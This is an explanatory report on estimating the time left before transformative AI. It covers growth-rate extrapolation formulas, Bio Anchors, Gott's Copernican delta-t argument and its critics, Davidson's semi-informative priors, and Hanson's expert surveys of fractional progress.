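# Delta-T reasoning: estimating the time left before transformative AI from the rate of progress

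## What delta-T reasoning is and how the arithmetic works

Delta-T reasoning is a way of estimating how much time remains before artificial intelligence transforms the world. A forecaster picks a quantity that grows as AI improves, decides how much of it a transformative AI would need, and divides the amount still needed by the field's current rate of progress. The answer is ΔT ("delta-T"), the time between now and a stated AI milestone. Since 2012, this calculation has produced answers from several centuries down to about a year, depending largely on the inputs people chose.

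The usual milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and readers tend to think it means something much smaller. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* tries to correct this by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than any change due to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

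Buck Shlegeris (2020) argued in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* that it would be foolish to make plans with concrete steps that come after transformative AI arrives, just as most five-year plans would be foolish for someone who knew that aliens were going to invade next year. ΔT therefore interests people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Their methods have to be ready before the systems that need them, so the time until transformative AI is the most time they can have.

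### Yardstick, finish line and speed

Every estimate of this kind requires the forecaster to choose a quantity whose growth to measure, the level of that quantity that counts as transformative AI, and how fast to assume the quantity will grow.

Bio Anchors, a forecast that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, illustrates the arithmetic. Cotra measured progress by the computation used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the day, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra estimated how much human-level AI would take from a weighted average of several guesses, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. The rate of progress was the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. With these figures, dating the arrival of human-level AI became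 "a matter of simple division", as Scott Alexander puts it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

People who seem to disagree about ΔT are often estimating the time to different endpoints. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between a capability first existing, being widely deployed, and measurably affecting society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The review also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

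Agreeing on the milestone doesn't make the disagreement go away, though. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, three forecasters gave medians for the same event, the point at which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Ege Erdil 40. Kokotajlo and Cotra even shared a yardstick, computing power, but Kokotajlo thought the job would take less of it, by a few factors of ten. Erdil doubted the yardstick itself, giving even odds that a model built on computing power would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. (A milestone, in other words, isn't yet a finish line. Somebody has to translate "can do remote jobs" into a number on a scale, and no measurement settles that translation in advance.)

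### The two formulas

If progress adds the same amount every year, the formula is the one for a car journey:

ΔT = remaining distance ÷ speed

Many of the quantities that forecasters use grow exponentially instead, which means that they double in a fixed time. After *n* doublings, a quantity stands at 2ⁿ times its current level. Setting that equal to the finish line and solving for *n* gives the number of doublings still to come, and multiplying by the length of each one gives the wait:

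ΔT = doubling time × log₂(finish line ÷ current level)

In an invented example, an AI scores 10 units on some scale, transformative AI requires a score of 1,000, and the score doubles every six months. The required score is 100 times the current one, and log₂(100) is about 6.6, so reaching it takes about 6.6 doublings. At six months each, that comes to about 40 months.

Suppose instead that progress is steady, with the score rising by 10 units every six months. After the first six months the two cases look the same, since the score has gone from 10 to 20 in both. But at 20 units a year, the steady case takes 49.5 years to cover the full 990 units. The choice of formula affects the estimate more here than any of the numbers put into it.

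Within the exponential formula, the inputs don't have equal weight. The doubling time multiplies everything, so halving it halves ΔT. The finish line sits inside a logarithm, so doubling it adds just one more doubling time:

| Change to the example | Doublings to go | ΔT |
|---|---|---|
| None (10 to 1,000, doubling every 6 months) | 6.6 | 40 months |
| Doubling time of 3 months | 6.6 | 20 months |
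| Doubling time of 12 months | 6.6 | 80 months |
| Finish line at 2,000 | 7.6 | 46 months |
| Finish line at 10,000 | 10.0 | 60 months |

(With steady progress, moving the finish line to 2,000 would roughly double the wait, to 99.5 years.)

A mistake about the current level works like a mistake about the finish line, because the calculation uses only the ratio between them. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) gives an example in which progress is measured by processor performance, and overestimating the present level of AI by a factor of 100,000 shifts the predicted date by less than 25 years. A factor of 100,000 is only 16.6 doublings, which take just under 25 years at eighteen months each.

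Bio Anchors underestimated the rate of progress, and errors in the rate change the forecast more than errors in the distance. By Alexander's account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than the forecast had assumed. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 6.5 and 3.5 months. Alexander estimates the distance at around 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, which would take nearly 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. The real models are more complicated, but faster growth shortens their timelines too. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors had a median of 2043, and when John Crox reran it with measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

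The finish line matters when few doublings remain, because one or two doublings are then a large share of the wait. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, revised both inputs to an estimate of when AI will be able to take over coding. The group measured progress by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. Kokotajlo lowered the finish line from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, and cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At the old doubling time, the lower finish line shortens the estimate by 1.6 doublings, or nearly nine months, regardless of how many doublings remain. The faster doubling time shortens it by a month and a half for every remaining doubling. So with fewer than about six doublings left, lowering the finish line shortens the estimate more than the faster doubling time does.

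Both formulas also assume that the speed of progress stays constant. They would predict too early a date if progress plateaued, and too late a date if the doubling time shrank. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an illustrative model of the second case, which starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and reaches infinity in under 17 months.

### Why early estimates used Moore's law

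Moore's law is a long-running pattern in which chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. People often use the name more loosely for the falling price of computing.

In an exercise Shlegeris suggests for the loose version, a machine that can do a person's intellectual work costs $10,000 an hour to run, and the price halves every eighteen months. A well-trained knowledge worker in a rich country costs about $100 an hour. The machine's price must fall a hundredfold to match that. This takes 6.6 halvings, the same as the number of doublings in the invented example, but here they take ten years. After another five years the price is down to $10 an hour, when Shlegeris expects the world to look very strange.

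Computing power appealed to early forecasters because it bore on AI and had a long record of steady growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treats the date of human-level AI as the product of three factors, including computing power and the progress of knowledge about cognition and algorithms. Only computing power can be extrapolated from a graph, and Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of either of the other two factors is enough to invalidate the whole prediction. Many people extrapolated anyway. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts that in 2005 Ray Kurzweil projected various technology trends up to the point where computers could emulate a human brain, and got a date of around 2029.

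The chip industry itself produced part of that steadiness. Sarma and colleagues recount how chip companies adopted Moore's law as a planning target, and Gordon Moore eventually called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A trend is probably safer to extrapolate when thousands of engineers are working to sustain it, but extrapolating it doesn't show how much computing a transformative AI needs.

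Moore's law is also slow compared with newer measures of progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares it with the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, difficulty increases more than a thousandfold in six years. Under Moore's law, the increase over six years is eightfold, and a thousandfold increase takes twenty years.

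### Best guesses and bounds

The same division can give a best guess, an upper bound or a lower bound, depending on where the forecaster sets the endpoint. For a best guess, the forecaster sets it at the level they think transformative AI requires. For an upper bound, they deliberately choose a level that should be more than enough, and get a date by which transformative AI should have arrived. For a lower bound, they choose a level that is necessary but might not be sufficient, and get a date before which there is no reason to expect transformative AI.

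Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues that Cotra's forecast is useful mainly for setting soft bounds. It leaves out things that are almost certain to matter, so it can't identify the most likely year. For example, suitable training data might be very hard to assemble, which would delay transformative AI, or a breakthrough in algorithms might bring it forward. But the forecast does show that by 2060 developers will be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, so Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. Karnofsky gives it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and two in three by 2100.

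Even an optimistic median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so it should not be used as a lower bound. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists three versions of Cotra's forecast, with medians of 2090 (conservative), 2050 (best guess) and 2040 (aggressive). The aggressive version put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 45%, so dates before 2040 were also worth preparing for.

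People planning alignment work need the lower bound most, because a safety method that comes too late can't help with the system it was meant for, while one that comes too early mostly uses up some money and effort. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that policy measures against dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also give the case against relying on this assumption too heavily, which is that effort spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, and that a distant enough catastrophe can justify almost any spending. So the lower bound has to be a date by which transformative AI has a real chance of arriving, say one in ten, rather than the earliest date anyone can imagine.

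The early end is also where Bio Anchors did worst. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of 2026. By today's estimates, someone who had used it to set a one-in-ten deadline would have chosen too late a date.

The median on its own is a poor guide to decisions about projects and careers, which also depend on the rest of the range. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord recommends hedging towards early arrival, but would not drop slow projects such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have any real effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book will probably be in time. Shlegeris doubts that present research can do much about an event more than 50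 years away, and would rethink a career in AI safety on learning that transformative AI was that far off.

### A note on the name

The term "delta-t argument" already has an established meaning that differs from the one in this report. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott set out a way to predict how long something will last using only how long it has lasted so far. Gott called this the "delta t argument", as Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. For estimates based on the rate of progress, which Gott's argument doesn't use, "delta-T" is only a description, with Δ as the usual symbol for a difference and T for time.

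## Estimating from elapsed time alone: Gott's delta-t argument

Applied to AI, Gott's argument needs only the length of time people have been searching for transformative AI and the assumption that the present isn't a special moment in that search. It doesn't need a measure of progress, an endpoint or a rate. Gott called the assumption the Copernican principle, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe. The resulting estimate is very vague, but it gives some idea of what a person could say about ΔT before looking at any AI system.

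### Deriving the rule

Any ongoing process that will one day end has completed some fraction *r* of its total duration. If the moment of observation isn't special, *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Now suppose the future of the process lasts exactly Y times as long as its past. The whole process then lasts 1 + Y times as long as the past, so *r* equals 1/(1 + Y). A longer future would make *r* smaller. The future therefore exceeds Y times the past whenever *r* is below 1/(1 + Y), and because *r* is uniform, the chance of that is the same number:

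P(future > Y × past) = 1 ÷ (1 + Y)

With Y = 1, the process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. For a 95% interval, Gott cuts 2.5%, or 1/40, off each end of the range. The remaining time has a 1/40 chance of being more than 39 times the elapsed time and a 1/40 chance of being less than 1/39 of it, so the interval runs from 1/39 to 39 times the elapsed time.

Gott thought of the rule on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, as the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott had no reason to think the visit came at any particular point in its history. So there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case its remaining life would be between one third and three times its age. That gave a range of 2⅔ to 24 more years, and the Wall came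 down 20 years later.

### Seventy years of AI research

The usual starting point for AI research is a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so the field is 70 years old in 2026. Gott's rule gives a median ΔT of 70 years, a 50% interval of about 23 to 210 years, and a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 2,730 years. The chance that the search ends within ten years is 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%.

The 95% interval is wide enough to contain almost any date a forecaster might seriously propose. Each year without success also adds a year to the elapsed time and so a year to the median time remaining, which makes the median date two years later.

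A 2015 forum post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, made the same calculation with a starting date of 1950. With 65 years elapsed, it put the chance of strong AI at 50% by 2080 and 95% within 1,300 years. The author thought few people would disagree with such a vague forecast, then presented a much less vague version.

### Counting research instead of years

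The second version treats the observer as a random point in the total volume of AI research, where the first used a random point in time. Publication counts suggested to the author that this volume doubled every five to ten years. Taking five, the post concluded that the field would do as much research by 2020 as it had done in its entire history, so that strong AI had a 50% chance of arriving by then. It put the chance at 95% within 15 to 20 years. (By Gott's rule, 95% takes 4.3 doublings, or nearly 22 years.)

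The change of unit matters so much because most of the work in a growing field is recent. Five years is only 7% of the time since 1956, but if research doubles every five years, half of all AI research was done in the last five. In both versions, the median is the point at which as much has been added as had already accumulated. That takes another 70 years if the unit is time, but only one doubling, or five years at that growth rate, if the unit is research.

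More generally, a future of Y times the past research requires the total to grow by a factor of 1 + Y, so the wait is the exponential formula with 1 + Y in place of the finish line divided by the current level:

ΔT = doubling time × log₂(1 + Y)

| | Counting years since 1956 | Counting research that doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median ΔT | 70 years | 5 years |
| 50% interval | 23 to 210 years | 2.1 to 10 years |
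| 95% interval | 1.8 to 2,730 years | 2 months to 27 years |
| Chance within ten years | 12.5% | 75% |

The estimates in the right-hand column don't depend on the field's age. A field that had doubled every five years for 30 years would get the same answers as one that had done so for 70. This version therefore estimates the time left from the rate of growth, using Gott's rule for the probability distribution over how much research is needed. It also assumes that growth continues, and the upper end of the 95% interval requires 40 times as much research as the field has ever done. The publication figures in the post don't clearly support a five-year doubling time. The number of papers grew by about 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010, which means a doubling time of 8.5 years, but the author went back to five because of the boom in neural networks.

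The Copernican principle doesn't specify which unit to use. The 2015 author admitted to not being an AI researcher, and so is hard to treat as a random draw from AI researchers. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* proposed sampling from people interested in when AI will arrive, who are also more numerous near its arrival. If their number grows exponentially, the median observer lives one doubling time before AI arrives.

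The argument also leaves the choice of process open. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer applies the premise to all of human history and concludes that commentators on AI should not expect to live through its most important moment. He compares a 100-year lifetime with 300,000 years of human existence, in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes and disputes in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. On those figures, the chance of any one event falling within a given lifetime is about 1 in 3,000. In his reply, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer adds that people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to think their times extraordinary. But the calculation gives a year in the Stone Age the same chance of producing AI as a year with computers. Counting people instead of years would also make the present look less unusual, since far more people are alive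 now than in most of prehistory.

Gwern (2025) makes a joke of this freedom in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*. Users of the forum LessWrong had mentioned the doomsday argument, which uses such reasoning to predict human extinction, 44 times in 16 years. By Gott's rule, the mentions should stop around 2041, which Gwern offers as a reason to relax about AI.

Gott's rule estimates when a process will end, but AI research could end without producing AI. One commenter on the 2015 post therefore suggested restating the conclusion as a 95% chance that the exponential growth of human AI research will have stopped by 2035. Growth might stop because AI had taken over the work, but also because the goal proved impossible, people lost interest, or money ran out. This reading seems right, and it means the rule's probabilities are at most upper limits on the chance that AI arrives by a given date.

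### Caves's objections

Caves's simplest objection is that people nearly always know something about the process they are observing, and Gott's rule doesn't use that knowledge. By the rule, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday would have a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another example, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and wakes to find that it has run for 20. The rule gives the prisoner a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, when exactly ten remain.

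To make the point with a bet, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of a university physics department. Six were over ten years old. For each of these, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so the six bets together were worth an expected $3,000 to Gott. He declined. All six dogs had died by the time Caves (2008) returned to the subject in a paper also called *Predicting future duration from present age*.

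Gott's defence was that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. Caves agrees, and thinks this defence exposes the rule's weakness. About half the people in a crowd at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean the 60-year-old in the next seat has an even chance of reaching 120. The rule holds for someone who knows that a process is under way but doesn't know its age. A prediction needs the age, and learning it changes the odds.

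The same dispute can be stated in Bayesian terms, where a forecaster starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and then updates it. Gott accepted a derivation that starts with a prior proportional to 1/T for the total duration T. This is the Jeffreys prior, which gives every tenfold range the same probability, so a duration of 1 to 10 years is as probable as one of 10 to 100. If the moment of observation is random, the probability density for finding the process at its present age *t* is also 1/T, provided T is longer than *t*. Multiplying the two gives a distribution proportional to 1/T², so the probability that T exceeds (1 + Y) × *t* is 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

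Caves argues that this leaves out a factor, because long processes are more likely to be under way at a random date. One that lasts a century is ten times as likely to be under way as one that lasts a decade. Weighting each duration T by its length accounts for this, and it exactly cancels the 1/T that came from the random moment. The result is the original prior without the durations shorter than the process's present age, so the Copernican principle contributes nothing to the prediction. To recover Gott's rule, the forecaster has to start with a prior proportional to 1/T², which Caves considers appropriate only for a process with no identifiable time scale.

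### What the defenders reply

Monton and Kierland think Caves attacks a version of the rule that Gott didn't hold. Gott had written that actual data on longevity should override it, and that it doesn't apply to radioactive decay at a known rate. (Gott did also apply it to Broadway plays, marriages and Gott's own lifespan, so the confusion isn't all Caves's fault.)

The main argument is a story about a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two of them. One has been shooting for minutes and the other for years. It would be surprising to catch the last moments of the second, but not of the first, so a geyser's age seems to be evidence of how much longer it will last. Suppose the visitor would also predict the same number whether a stopwatch read ten minutes or ten years, changing only the unit. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proved that only the Jeffreys prior gives predictions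 that don't depend on the time scale or the date of the visit.

They reply that Gott's derivation works without the missing factor of T if the prior describes the processes now under way instead of all the processes that ever exist, because that prior already includes the extra weight on long durations. They don't think rationality requires either choice of prior. They also defend a weaker claim, that age can be evidence of a longer future even where Gott's exact numbers are wrong. A couple married for years will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks, although nobody should use 1/(1 + Y) for either. For adults' lifespans, however, greater age means less time left.

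For AI, only the weaker claim is worth keeping, which is that a problem that has resisted 70 years of work is probably harder than one that has resisted two. AI research fails Caves's condition for using the exact rule because it has many time scales, such as the length of a research career and the doubling times of its inputs. The random-moment assumption is also doubtful. Monton and Kierland discuss Gott's own example of a wedding guest, who shouldn't use the rule on the marriage because the guest came to see it begin. Similarly, many people who ask about ΔT in 2026 are asking because AI has been improving quickly, so they aren't asking at a random moment. The 2015 post lists a similar worry among its own flaws.

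### Semi-informative priors

Caves advised putting what is known about time scales into the prior. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened. It treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 in the next year and about 20% by 2036. Gott's rule also gives 20%, since 1 − 64/80 = 0.2.

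The trouble with Laplace's rule shows up at the other end of the period. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. It also depends on the unit, because with a month as the trial the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Davidson's repair is to choose the starting chance from history. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is

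E(p) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how fast failure lowers the estimate. A small *v* means the forecaster was unsure how hard the problem was, and so learns more from each failure. Setting N = 2 and *v* = 1 gives Laplace's rule.

Davidson's central choice was N = 300 and *v* = 1, which implies even odds of success within the first 299 years. Davidson based this on several rough comparisons, including 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, which took a median of 75 years, and unsolved mathematical conjectures, which each have about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and considered any starting annual chance from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. Starting from 1/300, 64 years without success lower the annual chance only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about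 4%.

That low figure comes mainly from the starting assumption. The 64 years without success lower it only slightly, because someone who expected a project to take centuries would learn little from them. Davidson concluded that the failure so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036.

The estimate still depends on the choice of unit, as it did in the forum post. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computing power used to train the largest model. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials, and the central estimates rose to 8% for research and 15% for computing. Davidson gave each of the three definitions a 30% weight and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative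 priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the year when the combined probability reaches 10% at around 2044, and the median after 2100.

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement of the work defended Laplace's rule, arguing that a high starting chance was perhaps fair because the Dartmouth participants had been very optimistic. The commenter also said that calling AGI "highly ambitious" might count the same evidence twice, if people only know that it is ambitious because 65 years of work haven't produced it. Davidson answered that a technology able to automate nearly all labour would have deserved that description even in 1956, but conceded that hindsight might have made the chosen range too conservative.

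Davidson also argued against starting too optimistically. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. That rule makes early success very likely, so by 2020 the failures have raised the chance of impossibility to 92%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 1.6%. Lowering the first-year chance to 1/100 makes the failures less surprising and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 6.3%.

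The framework deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems then were very far from AGI. By 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low. After 70 years without AGI, the calendar-year version gives less than a 3% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and it would give the same figure if AI had made no progress since 1956.

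## The case for a long wait: how far the field came in twenty years

A forecaster can estimate progress by asking the people who made it. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, returned to an AI conference and asked a few people with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Hanson wrote in *AI Progress Estimate* that, at that rate, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe "a great many centuries".

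If a field covers 10% of the distance in twenty years, the whole journey takes 200 years and 180 remain. At 5%, the total is 400 years and 380 remain. Hanson later estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. He expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

The state of the art in 2012 made such figures easy to believe. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the conference was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and only 8% as describing something important in the video.

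### Why ask about the past

Researchers usually said 40 or 50 years when asked directly how long human-level AI would take. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained why he trusted their memories of past progress more than their forecasts. When people think about something distant and abstract, they tend to rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem knows which parts of it still don't work. People without that experience can mistake a success like AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, for a sign that everything else is close, as people did with chess in the 1960s.

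Direct forecasts also contradict each other. Hanson pointed out that researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything, although such computers should soon lead to those job losses. Grace's 2023 survey later found a similar gap of 69 years. The forecasts also changed quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved 13 years closer in a single year, and the median for full automation of labour had moved 48 years closer.

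Hanson also expects AI to advance through many small improvements, as most technologies have. If a single discovery could produce human-level AI, a mean wait of two centuries would still leave a 1-in-200 chance of it happening next year. If human-level AI takes thousands of small improvements, the field is unlikely to finish early by luck, and the actual wait should be close to the mean.

He considered the past a good guide only while the field remains in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. In 2019 he thought the AI boom looked like earlier booms, and he still expected a wait of at least a century.

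### Four answers from two surveys

Hanson went on asking experts until 2017. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016. It asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers at a constant speed, counting from 2020:

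| Who answered | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's sample: about 15 people, at least 20 years in their field | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, all respondents | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their field | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 years |
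| 2016 survey, answers about narrower subfields | 44 years |

The method divides the years worked by the fraction of the distance covered, then subtracts the years that have already passed. For someone who answered 5% in 2012, 20 years of work implies a total of 400 years. Subtracting those 20 years and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020 leaves the 372 in the table.

Much of the tenfold difference between 372 and 36 years seems to come from experience. AI Impacts suggests two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that veterans average it with slow early decades, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Acceleration alone would have to be very fast to explain the whole gap. If the distance covered doubles every five years, someone with twenty years in the field should get an answer about twice as long as someone with five. The survey's most experienced group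 got an answer six times as long as its least experienced group. (There were only eight people in the most experienced group, though, so the 142 could easily have been quite different.)

Hanson's sample also included subfields missing from the 2016 survey, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. He asked people to judge a subfield as they would have defined it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can define it to include only what went well. The answers still varied enormously. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists 20% for natural language processing, under 1% for robotic grasping and under 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand. Two experts said that constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, had been at or past human level twenty years earlier. A third put the closely related field of constraint reasoning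 at 10%, and slowing down. People evidently meant different things by "human level", and if progress is linear, an error in judging that level carries directly into the estimate of the time left.

### The same 5% on two curves

Suppose the experts were right about the past, and AI had covered 5% of the distance by 2012. At a steady 5% every twenty years, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. If the distance covered instead doubles every five years, the rest would take about 22 years, because going from 5% to 100% takes log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings.

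| Year | Steady progress | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5% | 5% |
| 2017 | 6.25% | 10% |
| 2022 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 2027 | 8.75% | 40% |
| 2032 | 10% | 80% |
| 2034 | 10.5% | 100% |

If progress follows the doubling curve, the field is still less than halfway to transformative AI seven years before reaching it. A veteran of the field could correctly report in 2027 that most of the work remains, but it would be a serious mistake to infer a long wait from that.

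The experts' disagreements also matter less on the doubling curve. On the steady curve, an answer of 1% leaves 1,980 years and an answer of 20% leaves 80 years. The same answers leave 33 and 12 years on the doubling curve.

The five-year doubling time is invented, and a ten-year one would give 43 years. But the respondents gave some evidence about whether progress was accelerating. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that it was accelerating in their subfield. AI Impacts recorded the views of nine people in Hanson's sample, of whom four said progress was accelerating, three that it was steady and two that it was slowing. We can't calculate a doubling time from these answers, but they are hard to reconcile with a constant rate of progress.

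People can easily underestimate this kind of curve even when they know about it. In 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had scored 94% by September 2026. Reviewing this and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd partly blames a failure to appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

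### What the linear estimate assumes about inputs

*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) cited Hanson's estimate and a lack of breakthroughs since AlphaGo to argue that AGI had at most a 1 to 2% chance of arriving within ten years. The post said that growing investment might speed up progress, but probably not by orders of magnitude, since AI was already attracting so much excitement. A commenter replied that some important inputs had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012.

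That reply points to a serious problem with the linear method. The progress that Hanson's experts remembered came over twenty years in which the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. Assuming the same progress over the next twenty years "at current rates" therefore means assuming another thousandfold increase, and the same again for each twenty years after that. A wait of 372 years contains 18.6 such periods, so human-level AI would arrive after computing power had grown by a factor of about 10⁵⁶.

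A more careful calculation separates the price of computing from the money available to buy it. If the price keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, a dollar will buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much computing after 372 years. If the world economy grows at 3.5% a year, there will also be about 10⁵ times as much money to spend. Together these would multiply the size of the largest training run by 10⁵³, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

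This is far more computation than evolution used to produce human beings, and more than ordinary computers could have performed with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, so the requirement can't plausibly be that high. The 142-year answer implies about 10⁴³ FLOP. That is within the range of estimates for evolution, so it isn't absurd, but it still seems like a lot for engineers who can design things on purpose.

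Hanson could accept part of this. He has suggested that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms, and has measured the wait for AI in doublings of the world economy as well as in years. On that view, though, he is estimating how much input AI needs, so the wait gets shorter if inputs grow faster.

Another possible defence is that computing power isn't the bottleneck, because nobody would know how to build a human-level AI even with unlimited computers. Most of the huge total of computing would then be useless. But research effort was growing too. If AI publications kept growing as they did between 1995 and 2010, the number published each year would be about ten trillion times larger after 372 years. It is hard to believe that finding the missing ideas would take that much research.

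More likely, the experts' percentages would rise faster as inputs grew, and much of the visible progress would come near the end. The evolution of intelligence may have followed a similar pattern. Most people would probably say that an AI as clever as a chimpanzee was well under 90% of the way to human level. Yet when chimpanzees appeared, more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans had already passed, and chimpanzee brains are within a factor of ten of ours in size.

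Computing for the largest models grew about tenfold a year for several years in the 2010s, but nobody could keep that up for the 32 or 36 years that the shorter survey answers imply. Progress may slow when spending on AI can no longer outgrow the economy. That possible slowdown is a much better argument for a long wait than the experts' percentages.

### How the survey answers held up

Some of the individual answers can be compared with later progress in AI. In 2012, Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way in twenty years. At that rate, it would have advanced another 2.5% over the following decade. Mitchell's research used puzzles in which a solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another string in the same way. By the early 2020s, an OpenAI language model solved nine out of ten of these puzzles in an informal trial.

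Claire Cardie's figure for natural language processing was 20%, and Peter Norvig agreed. At that rate, the field should have covered about another 10% by 2023. By then, it was getting hard to name a pure language task on which the best models were worse than people.

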